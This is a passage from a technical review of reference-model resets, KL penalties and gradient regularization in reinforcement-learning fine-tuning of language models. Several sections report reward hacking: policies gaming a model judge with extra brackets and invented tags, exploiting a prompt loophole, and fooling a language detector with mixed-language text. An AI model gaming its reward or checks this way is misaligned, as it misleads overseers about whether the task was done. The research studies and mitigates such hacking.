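The final model gained 14.7 points over the starting model in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. The report's results section instead gives gains of 15.7 for mathematics, 25.9 for science and 22.0 for instruction following. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets even on easy arithmetic, and training fixed this. The final model often made little progress on harder kinds of puzzle.

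These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers decided when to intervene using scores on a validation set that included parts of the final benchmarks. The benchmarks also cover the same areas as the training data, so they don't measure whether the model's other abilities changed.

### What the Codeforces collapse shows

The best evidence for resets comes from the end of Run 1. When the researchers extended this run, its validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Run 2 used the same data and settings but started with a hard reset, and the score recovered. This is close to a controlled comparison, whereas the later resets came with new data, a new reward or more responses per prompt.

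But a hard reset both replaces the reference model and restarts the optimizer. The optimizer, AdamW, uses running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares to set the direction and size of the next step. If unusual gradients had distorted these averages, restarting the optimizer could have stabilized training even with the old reference. The researchers did not test either change alone.

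The comparison also doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the choice of checkpoint. The researchers describe the new reference only as a more recent snapshot of the policy. If Run 2 resumed from a checkpoint before the drop, that alone would have restored the score, even with the old reference. And if part of the drop was noise, some recovery was likely anyway, because the researchers intervened when a score was low.

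The experiment shows that a small model can keep improving through several rounds of training that include resets, but not how much of the improvement came from the new references.

### Whether the penalty dominated the update

The formula for the optimal policy suggests that NVIDIA's penalty was too weak to limit the final policy. At β = 0.0001, a reward of 1 outweighs a divergence of up to 10,000 nats, or more than one nat per token in an 8,000-token response. The optimal policy for a fixed reference would therefore solve nearly every problem that the starting model had any realistic chance of solving. If the fixed reference did hold the model back, it must have done so by slowing or disturbing training toward that optimum.

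How it could do this depends on how the software computes the penalty. Both DeepSeek and NVIDIA give the same estimate of the KL divergence:

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π

Suppose training differentiates this expression for each token. The update then pushes the token's log-probability with a strength of

A + β(ρ − 1)

where A is the advantage, the response's reward relative to its group, and is typically around 1 in size. If the policy has made a token more likely than it was under the reference, ρ is below 1 and the penalty subtracts at most 0.0001. If the policy has made the token rarer, the penalty pushes its probability back up, but this push reaches a strength of 1 only when the reference considers the token about 10,000 times as likely as the policy does. The penalty therefore barely restrains new habits and mostly keeps old options from vanishing.

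A few tokens can also make the estimate spike. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives 0.5, the estimate for that token is 493. With the two probabilities reversed, it is only 5.2. The policy rarely samples such a token, so the average is still correct over enough samples. However, a sudden jump in a logged KL curve doesn't necessarily mean the whole policy has moved.

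The size of each loss term is a poor measure of how much it contributes to the update. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss stays near zero even while the model is learning. The KL term can therefore be the largest part of the loss and still contribute little to the update. But the reward gradients of different responses partly cancel, while the penalty pushes the model in a consistent direction, so its effect over many steps can be larger than its share of a single update suggests. Measuring the two gradients separately would show whether the penalty dominated.

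### A test that changes only the reference

Zhang and Zhang tested the reference schedule separately in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards for 8,000 updates at β = 0.01. They either kept the reference fixed or replaced it with a copy of the current policy every 160 or 320 updates. They compared three algorithms, two of which use the reference in an unusual way.

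These two algorithms work with an adjusted reward:

R = r − β · log(π/π_ref)

Like the method behind the Kimi models, both rely on R being the same for every response to a prompt at the optimum. AGRO, an earlier method, trains the policy to reduce the variance of R among sampled responses. Zhang and Zhang's own method, GGPO, instead minimizes

β · log(mean of exp(R/β)) − mean of R

which is zero only if all the values of R in the group are equal. The third algorithm was ordinary GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

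| Algorithm | Fixed reference | Reset every 320 updates | Reset every 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.64 | 42.48 | 42.40 |
| AGRO | 41.48 | 43.86 | 45.07 |
| GGPO | 32.96 | 44.96 | 46.58 |

Resets made no difference to GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek and NVIDIA used, but they raised AGRO's score by 3.6 points and GGPO's by 13.6. GRPO was the best of the three with a fixed reference but the worst with a reset every 160 updates. The ranking of training algorithms can therefore depend on the reference schedule.

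The results for each algorithm's default setting (a fixed reference for GRPO, resets every 160 updates for AGRO and GGPO) come from three training seeds, whose averages varied by about 0.2 points. The other results come from one seed each. The gains for AGRO and GGPO are much larger than the variation between seeds, while the differences for GRPO are about the same size as it.

The way each algorithm weights responses offers a better explanation of the gains from resets than the optimum does. The optimum can't explain them because, at β = 0.01, even a single round that reached it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so a fixed reference leaves almost unlimited room for improvement in theory. Suppose two responses in a group are both correct, but the policy has raised the log-probability of one by 20 nats more than the other, which is only 0.02 nats per token in a 1,000-token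 response. GGPO weights responses in proportion to exp(R/β), so it gives one of them about 500 million times the weight of the other. For AGRO, the same difference changes R by only 0.2, compared with a gap of 1 between right and wrong answers.

As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the differences between correct responses' log-ratios are likely to grow, and GGPO learns from fewer of those responses. A reset returns all the log-ratios to zero, so correct responses count equally again. The reference can so dominate the update, as NVIDIA's researchers suspected, but this depends on the algorithm. GRPO's token-level penalty has no comparable effect on how much each correct response counts.

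The GRPO result doesn't rule out a benefit from resets in NVIDIA's setting. The score in the GRPO experiment held steady without resets, so there was no collapse for a reset to repair. The model, tasks and β also differed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* did find that resets raised the true reward when the reward model was imperfect.

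Frequent resets did not reduce the range of problems that a model trained with GGPO could solve. With resets every 160 updates, the model solved 73.9 percent of the benchmark problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 62.7 percent for the base model and 69.4 percent for the better of the other two algorithms. This result comes from one seed, and GGPO itself favors correct responses whose probability has risen least during training, so the resets may have contributed little to the gain.

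### Resets when the task requires drift

In some tasks, the policy has to move far from its starting model to succeed. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question. Reasoning models often think in English even when the user writes in Thai or Korean, and forcing them to switch usually lowers their accuracy.

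Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning in which 30 percent of the steps, defined as lines of text, were in the target language. They then used reinforcement learning to raise that share gradually. A well-formed correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if the share of its steps in the target language met a threshold. The threshold started at 10 percent. Every 40 updates, it rose by 10 points if at least 90 percent of the correct, well-formed responses met it, up to a maximum of 95 percent.

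A fixed reference works against this schedule. Suppose a response has 50 reasoning steps, and the starting model writes each one in the target language with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A policy that writes every step in the target language then diverges from the starting model by 115 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.115, which is more than the language bonus. If the reference instead uses the target language in 90 percent of steps, the penalty falls to 0.005.

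Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty from the start slowed the change of language. They therefore waited until the measured KL loss exceeded 0.2, made the current policy the reference, and applied a penalty with β = 0.001. Their reset thus depends on how far the policy has moved, whereas DeepSeek used a step count and NVIDIA relied on the researchers' judgment. But a few unusual tokens can also trigger a KL threshold if the software uses the estimate above.

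On MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, 32.3 percent of the smaller model's responses were both correct and at least 90 percent in the target language, compared with 23.4 percent for the best competing method. For the larger model, the figures were 37.1 and 34.0 percent. The larger model also kept most of its ability in English: its accuracy was 45.0 percent, compared with 46.1 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

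To test the reference update, Wang and colleagues removed both the reset and the KL penalty, and performance dropped substantially. The drop could come entirely from losing the penalty, which would have steadied the late stage of training. Separating the effect of the reset from that of the penalty would require a run that keeps the penalty but always measures it from the starting model. Their observation that an early penalty slows the switch suggests that such a run would do poorly, but they report no scores for one.

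### The case for dropping the penalty

Developers who keep replacing the reference and set β to 0.001 or less could also drop the penalty altogether. NVIDIA's researchers cite four projects from 2025 whose teams argued for this: DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's open reasoning models. All four teams argued that a model naturally moves far from its starting point when it learns long chains of reasoning, so penalizing that movement makes little sense. Mechanical checks also leave fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and forward passes that the reference needs.

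*Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the KL penalty often concerns base models without supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA's model could already write coherent reasoning, so there was more to preserve. Practice doesn't always follow this distinction, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model and still kept a small penalty.

NVIDIA's researchers also compared four ways of training. Under GRPO without a KL penalty, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low, so the model settled on a narrow range of outputs. The other three reduced this problem: a KL penalty of 0.0001, DAPO's higher clipping limit without a penalty, and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell too low. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with DAPO's clipping.

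This comparison shows that even a tiny penalty can have a visible effect, which fits the earlier calculation that the penalty mainly keeps rare tokens from disappearing. It also shows that a developer can get some of the same benefit without a reference model. A new reference is a copy of the current policy, so it lacks any variety the policy has already lost. NVIDIA's resets may therefore have worked against one of the researchers' main reasons for keeping the penalty, which was to keep outputs varied, though other parts of the recipe, such as a high sampling temperature, also helped with this.

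The argument that mechanical checks make the penalty unnecessary depends on how complete those checks are. In NVIDIA's third run, the model began to repeat its answers without ending the response, despite a weak penalty. The researchers stopped this by changing the reward. Wang and colleagues found a clearer case of a failed check when they reproduced M-Thinker, a competing method that used an automatic language detector and a judge model that compared the reasoning with English. The trained model mixed Chinese and English into a response to a Thai question, and the detector still classified the text as Thai with more than 99.999 percent confidence.

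## Reference resets against an imperfect reward model

A program that checks answers against known solutions makes few mistakes. A reward model makes many more, and it becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Two papers from overlapping teams found that resetting the reference often helps with this problem, although in theory resets only amount to a weaker KL penalty and can't help.

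### Changing only the reference

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) corrected the reward model during training by retraining it after every 100,000 training samples. They used the original preference data but gave more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to write. The corrected reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, so they also reset the reference model to that policy.

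They also ran PPO with the new reference and the original reward model to isolate the effect of the reference. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared its summaries with those in the dataset. Ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of the comparisons. Changing only the reference raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent.

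Restarting the optimizer and the value network without changing the reference gave only 60.0 percent. This result comes from one seed, but it suggests that the new reference mattered more than the fresh optimizer in NVIDIA's hard resets, which always combined the two.

Moving the reference also lets the policy drift further from the initial model, and that alone could explain the gain. The researchers tried other values of β in ordinary PPO, and none matched their full method. But that method also used a corrected reward model, so the comparison doesn't show whether moving the reference does more than weakening the penalty.

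### The summarization experiment

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the final version's title has "Mitigates" instead of "Prevents"). They used the same summarization task, TL;DR, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold reward.

For each policy, they fine-tuned a model on example summaries, sampled pairs of summaries from it and had the gold model label 278,496 pairs. They then trained a proxy reward model on these labels, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They trained the policy against the proxy using a variant of GRPO with one gradient step per batch, which left the KL penalty as the main restraint on the policy.

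The researchers copied the policy into the reference every 200 steps, regardless of the scores. They tuned β separately for each method. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred each policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Policy | Supervised model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
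|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for the larger Pythia model, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. Qwen 1.5B already had the highest score with a fixed reference, so its proxy may have left less room for improvement. The table does not report variation between seeds. As a rough comparison, PPO's win rate with Pythia 1B on this task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three seeds in the 2025 paper, and the three gains are well above that.

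TR-DPO stayed within 2 points of DPO, so these experiments did not reproduce the gains its developers reported on chat benchmarks. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets did not improve DPO because it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They also point out that TR-DPO's original justification can't explain the GRPO results, because it concerned training on stored pairs.

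### Resets against a weaker penalty

NVIDIA's researchers introduced reference resets because the KL term seemed to dominate the loss. If that were the only problem resets solve, lowering β should work just as well. The theory predicts the same, since i ideal rounds at strength β have the same optimum as a fixed reference at β/i.

Ackermann and colleagues first compared resets with a range of fixed penalties on Pythia 1B, plotting gold reward against drift from the supervised model. No fixed β matched the curve with resets. The range seems wide enough for a fair test. Seven 200-step rounds at β = 0.3 correspond to a fixed β of about 0.043, and the range included values above and below that.

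They then kept the supervised model as the reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, so that each round had the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets, so part of the benefit of resets may come from a strong penalty early in training.

A third comparison, between a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and resets at β = 0.3, shows where the theory fails. The formula predicts equal policies after five rounds, at step 1,000. The researchers instead counted five resets and compared the runs at step 1,200. The proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward, which is the one that matters, was much higher with resets.

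Ackermann and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the schedule and the resets to where the penalty keeps the policy. After a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near a region found to be good in the previous round, whereas a schedule only lets the policy move further from the supervised model. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the previous round having ended in a good region.

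### How long to keep each reference

The researchers also varied the number of steps between resets on Pythia 1B, training every policy for 1,500 steps. Longer intervals gave more gold reward at equal drift and perhaps a higher final score. They found that an interval of 400 took too much compute, so they used 200 for most experiments.

Each reference was kept for a long time compared with those in the reasoning runs. Every step used a new batch, so each reference served for 200 batches, compared with 25 for R1-Zero. Ackermann and colleagues also recommend continuing past the point where scores stop improving, whereas NVIDIA used that point as a signal to reset.

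In the 2025 experiments, Ackermann and colleagues had also found that changing the reward model and reference every 100,000 samples worked better than changing them every 25,000 or 50,000. They attributed this to the value network, which was inaccurate just after each restart. GRPO has no value network, so the newer result needs a different explanation.

### The argument from flatness

Ackermann and colleagues' proposed explanation is that exploitable errors in a reward model tend to be narrow spikes. Suppose a judge model gives a wrong answer a high score only when the answer's brackets are arranged in a certain way. A small change to the brackets removes the high score, although the answer is just as wrong. A policy that settles on a broad plateau of high reward is therefore less likely to be exploiting such an error.

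To make this precise, call two responses a sharp pair if they are at most a distance δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the true difference within such a pair is at most Lδ. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. The resulting error satisfies

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

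Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and the excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, the factor in front of the probability is 0.22. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022 nats, whereas predicting 50% for every pair gives a total loss of 0.69 nats.

The other half of the proof connects flatness to the number of sharp pairs. It treats a response as a point in continuous space, equal to a mean chosen by the policy plus Gaussian noise Z of fixed spread. It also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most s per unit of distance. If moving the mean by up to D lowers the expected proxy reward by at most ℓ, the slope at the mean is no larger than

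G = ℓ/D + sD/2 + s · E‖Z‖

As long as K/δ is larger than G, a sharp pair then requires at least one response further from the mean than r = (K/δ − G)/s, so

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r)

A flatter maximum has a smaller ℓ, which lowers G, raises r and makes sharp pairs rarer.

Language models don't satisfy these assumptions. A response is a string of tokens, not a mean plus Gaussian noise, and it's hard to define a distance between responses under which the true reward changes smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, but they don't prove the result for that case.

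A second limitation would remain even if the assumptions held. The inequality for the excess loss is a lower bound, so it proves that sharp pairs cause errors, but not that a policy without sharp pairs has an accurate reward model. A reward model that consistently overrates long summaries could be perfectly flat over a broad region. The researchers concede that their argument doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong.

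The proof also doesn't cover resets. The link to them comes from earlier work showing that ordinary gradient descent is slightly biased toward regions with small gradients. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this bias matters mostly late in training, so each round should continue after the reward has leveled off. But their runs used the Adam optimizer, and results about ordinary gradient descent don't automatically apply to it.

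### Evidence for the mechanism

To test the explanation, the researchers tracked three quantities during a Pythia 1B run with resets. The first was the size of the gradient. The second was sharpness, the largest drop in proxy reward after any of 32 random changes to the policy's weights. The third was the proxy's error on new pairs of summaries that the current policy generated and the gold model labeled.

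After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, and sharpness and the reward model's error fell with it. The next round could then start with a more accurate reward model.

Gradients shrink whenever training approaches an optimum, so the fall in sharpness and proxy error is more informative than the shrinking gradient. But three curves that move together in one run don't show that flatness caused the better accuracy, because some other change in the policy late in each round could have caused both.

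In another of their plots, runs with resets had a higher gold reward than runs without them even when the proxy's error was the same, which suggests that the proxy's accuracy does not fully explain the benefit of resets. Resets also never made the proxy more accurate than it had been at the start of training.

Huang and colleagues instead explain the benefit of resets as preventing the best response from losing probability during training. Their guarantees concern the reward being optimized, so their account is a poor fit for the β = 0.06 comparison, where the proxy rewards were similar and only the gold rewards differed. It could still explain faster learning elsewhere.

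### Weaker results on AlpacaFarm

The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of varied instructions for chatbots. Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the preference pairs and to judge the final policies against reference responses. They stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, and tuned the strength of every method. Gradient regularization, in the last row, penalizes large gradients directly and uses no reference model.

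| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the pipeline twice more with new supervised and reward models. Over the three runs, win rates were 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent with a fixed reference, and 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 percent with resets. The averages were almost identical, at 30.4 and 30.6 percent, while gradient regularization averaged 32.6 percent.

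Resets beat gradient regularization only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This fits poorly with the proposed mechanism, because if resets work by steering the policy away from the reward model's errors, they should help most when there are many errors.

Early stopping may have hidden some of the benefit of resets. It helps the fixed reference by ending a run before overoptimization does much damage, and it may also end a run before resets have had time to help. The runs lasted at most 500 or 1,000 steps, so resetting every 200 steps allows at most two or four resets.

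### Penalizing the gradient directly

Gradient regularization changes how each update is computed:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, g₁, at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily by a small multiple ε of g₁.
3. Compute a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses.
4. Restore the weights and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The difference between the two gradients measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the gradient. Adding it to the update pushes the policy towards places where the gradient is small. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty is zero there for broad and narrow peaks alike. The penalty works because noise in training keeps moving the policy off the top, and the surrounding slopes are steeper on a narrow peak.

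The method needs no reference model, but it needs a second forward and backward pass. In the paper's mathematics runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. The paper's formula multiplies the correction by γ/2, but the published code multiplies it by γ, so the strength setting is worth checking when copying the method.

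Gradient regularization looks much weaker on the summarization task. In a side experiment with Pythia 1B, its best win rate was 58.4 percent, compared with 62.2 for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1 for resets in the main table. The side experiment used one seed and may have trained for fewer steps, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they are a reason to doubt that gradient regularization is better than resets in general.

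### Rule-based and model-judged mathematics

The remaining experiments compared gradient regularization, a KL penalty, and no penalty, but did not include resets. The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one version, a program checked the answers, and in the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on the test set, in percent.

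| Training | Rule-based, 0.5B | Rule-based, 1.5B | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 46.7 | 72.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.3 | 72.4 | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 50.9 | 75.7 | 42.8 | 67.8 |

When the program checked answers, the KL penalty slightly lowered accuracy, which is consistent with many reasoning teams having dropped it. With the model judge, training without a penalty destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems while the judge's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to get high scores by adding extra brackets and invented markup tags. The gradient grew sharply as this began, which is consistent with the proposed mechanism.

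The KL penalty prevented the worst of the collapse, but its β of 0.05 came from the earlier chat and summarization work. The researchers tuned neither β nor γ for these runs, and a better β might narrow the gap.

Even the rule-based reward had a weakness, because it gave up to 3 points for correct formatting but only up to 2 for a correct answer. Without regularization, the smaller model concentrated on formatting and lost some accuracy. With gradient regularization, its formatting was slightly worse, but it gave more correct answers.

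In a similar experiment on the harder MATH dataset, accuracy was 57.6 percent with gradient regularization and 54.8 percent without. After step 250, the unregularized model's accuracy rose only on the easiest fifth of questions. Ackermann and colleagues say that the model came to focus on easy questions, but its largest drop was on the second-easiest fifth, from 76.2 to 73.9 percent, so the pattern is closer to a general decline.

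An outside test was less favorable to gradient regularization. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let the model earn reward without solving them. After one pass over the data, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularization and 0.19 without it. After two passes, it was zero in both cases.

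Deng and colleagues' own method restricts updates to directions that the weights moved in during a short phase of training on clean examples. It kept the true reward above 0.5, but it needs those clean examples, and they call the study preliminary. They compared methods under shared settings, so a stronger gradient penalty might have worked for longer. The loophole may also have been a flat optimum. If a shortcut earns full reward however the model words its response, there is no narrow peak for the penalty to steer training away from.

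## EMA Policy Gradient and the stability of a moving-average reference

EMA Policy Gradient (EMA-PG), which Zhang and Ba presented at ICML 2026, moves the reference gradually, whereas resets move it in jumps that are often hundreds of steps apart. EMA-PG makes two changes to GRPO. It uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, as WARP does, and it computes the token-level KL penalty exactly for the most likely tokens instead of estimating it only from the sampled token. The paper also analyzes how far such a reference trails the policy and when the gap between them becomes unstable.

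### The comparison with target networks

Zhang and Ba compare the moving reference to a target network in deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the long-run reward of each action. The training target is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. If that estimate came from the network being trained, every update would also change the target, and an overestimate could lead to larger ones. Practitioners therefore take the estimate from an older copy of the network, called the target network, which they replace at intervals or update as a moving average.

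EMA-PG constructs its reference the same way, and Zhang and Ba also borrow from Q-learning the practice of updating the average only periodically, every ten iterations. But a target network supplies much of what the Q-network learns to predict, whereas GRPO learns from a reward that doesn't depend on the reference. The success of target networks is therefore a reason to try a moving reference, but it doesn't show that GRPO needs one.

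### How far the reference trails the policy

Consider a single direction in parameter space. Let δ be the policy's lead over the reference in that direction, g the slope of the expected reward, and a the learning rate. For a small lead, the KL divergence is about ½λδ², where the curvature λ measures how strongly a move in this direction changes the model's output probabilities. The slope of the penalty is then βλδ, so one training step changes the policy's position θ to

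θ + a·g − aβλ·δ

In the same step, the reference closes a share μ of the gap. The new lead is therefore

δ_new = (1 − μ − aβλ) · δ + a·g

Each step multiplies the lead by 1 − μ − aβλ, and the reward then adds a·g. If the gradient and curvature stay constant, each step multiplies any deviation from the settled lead by the same factor.

| Size of aβλ | Multiplier | Behavior of the gap |
|---|---|---|
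| At most 1 − μ | 0 or above | Settles smoothly |
| Between 1 − μ and 2 − μ | Between −1 and 0 | Overshoots in alternate directions, then settles |
| 2 − μ or more | −1 or below | Never settles; above the limit, the swings grow |

With μ = 0.01 and aβλ = 1.5, the multiplier is −0.51, so a deviation of 10 units becomes −5.1 and then 2.6. With aβλ = 2.1, the multiplier is −1.11 and the swings grow by 11 percent per step. The condition has to hold in the direction with the greatest curvature. Zhang and Ba show that this curvature is at most the average squared length of the gradient of a response's log-probability, which a developer can estimate from samples.

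A fixed reference is slightly safer by this test because its limit is 2 instead of 2 − μ. A developer can use the analysis to work out how strong the penalty can be before it starts to overcorrect. The analysis doesn't show that averaging makes training steadier, and it doesn't cover other causes of collapse, such as a flawed reward.

### How fast the policy keeps moving

Once the lead has settled, the reward's push and the two forces that close the gap are in balance:

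δ* = a·g / (μ + aβλ)

Putting this lead into the policy's update gives its speed:

speed = a·g · μ / (μ + aβλ)

Without a penalty, the policy would move at speed a·g. With the penalty, it moves at a fraction μ/(μ + aβλ) of that speed. For a fixed reference, μ = 0, so the fraction is zero and the policy stops where the penalty cancels the reward's push. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the optimum formula to make the related point that a fixed reference keeps its influence on the training target however long training lasts.

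The table shows this calculation for a low-curvature direction and a high-curvature direction, when μ = 0.01 and the unpenalized policy moves one unit per step.

| Quantity | aβλ = 0.01 | aβλ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference: distance at which the policy stops | 100 | 11 |
| Moving reference: settled lead | 50 | 10 |
| Moving reference: settled speed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Moving reference: distance after 1,000 steps | 525 | 109 |
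| No penalty: distance after 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The policy moves at half its unpenalized speed in the low-curvature direction and at a tenth of it in the high-curvature direction. In both cases, the KL divergence from the current reference would level off, as it would with a fixed reference, even though the policy keeps moving.

When aβλ is much larger than μ, the speed is about μg/(βλ), which doesn't depend on the learning rate and is proportional to μ/β. The same ratio governs long runs in the idealized account of moving averages. Dividing the gradient by the curvature also favors movement that raises the reward without changing the output much.

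Random pushes that average out to zero have a different effect. Suppose noise typically moves the policy one unit per step in a direction that doesn't affect the reward, again with μ and aβλ both at 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the policy's typical distance from the start is 32 units without a penalty, 17 with the moving reference and 7 with a fixed one. The moving reference slows the wandering but doesn't stop it, so it can't be relied on to keep equally good solutions in their original proportions.

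### Where the analysis stops applying

The formulas assume a constant gradient and curvature. In practice, gradients shrink as the model learns to solve its training problems, so a policy with a moving reference can stop changing even without the penalty. The quadratic form of the KL divergence is also accurate only when the policy is close to the reference.

The optimizer is a bigger obstacle to using the numbers. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam with a learning rate of one millionth and β = 0.001. With plain gradient steps, aβλ would reach 0.01 only if λ were ten million. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the effective learning rate can be far higher and varies between weights. Without measuring both the effective learning rate and λ, a developer can't tell whether the penalty is slowing the policy by half or hardly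 at all.

The analysis updates the average after every step, but the training runs updated it every ten iterations. Zhang and Ba recommend μ between 0.05 and 0.1 per update. A past policy's weight in the average then halves in about 66 iterations at μ = 0.1 and about 135 at μ = 0.05. Using μ = 0.1 every ten iterations is nearly equivalent to WARP's 0.01 per step.

### Computing the penalty on the likeliest tokens

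The exact token-level KL divergence at each position in a response is a sum over every token in the vocabulary. Storing all those probabilities for long responses takes too much memory, so most software estimates the sum from the one token the policy sampled. This estimate is noisy. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, the reference gives them 0.80 and 0.19, and the models agree on all other tokens. The KL divergence is 0.039 nats, but the estimate, which is the log-ratio of the sampled token, has a standard deviation of 0.25 nats.

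The top-k estimator computes the terms for the k most likely tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a sample. In the example, k = 2 would remove all the noise. The method is ordinary sampling when k = 0 and exact when k equals the vocabulary size. Zhang and Ba mostly used k = 32. In their revised paper, they prove that the top-k estimate is never noisier than an estimate from one token drawn from the same distribution.

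Top-k reverse KL estimates the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), using the policy's k most likely tokens, while top-k forward KL estimates KL(π_ref ‖ π) using the reference's. The forward version is closer to common practice than it may appear, because differentiating the estimate that DeepSeek and NVIDIA use, ρ − log ρ − 1, token by token gives, on average, the gradient of the forward KL.

Computing the penalty exactly avoids the sudden large pushes that sampling can cause. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001, the reference gives it 0.5, and β = 0.001. The sampled penalty does almost nothing to restore that token until the policy writes it, about once in a thousand visits, and then pushes it up with a strength of 0.5, which is comparable to the push from the reward. The exact penalty applies a strength of 0.0005 on every visit, so the average effect is the same.

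The original estimator left out a correction term, and the revised derivation shows that this biases the gradient. The reverse KL version slightly lowered the total probability of the listed tokens, and the forward KL version slightly raised it. Both versions improved the search results, so the bias probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Mathematics with a distilled model

Zhang and Ba trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which NVIDIA also started from, on 40,000 mathematics problems. Both methods used GRPO with DAPO's higher upper clipping limit. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

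| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO, fixed reference | EMA-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The gain over GRPO is modest but appears on all six benchmarks. EMA Policy Gradient attributes the gain to the moving reference in its discussion of the results, but to both changes together in its abstract, so it's unclear how well the table isolates the effect of the reference.

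EMA-PG also improved pass@16. Zhang and Ba suggest that a moving reference can reduce the loss of variety common in reasoning training, although higher accuracy alone can also raise pass@16.

These results seem to conflict with Zhang and Zhang's experiment, where replacing the reference made no difference to GRPO. That experiment used a base model, a β ten times higher, and resets instead of a moving average. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

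### Answering questions with a search engine

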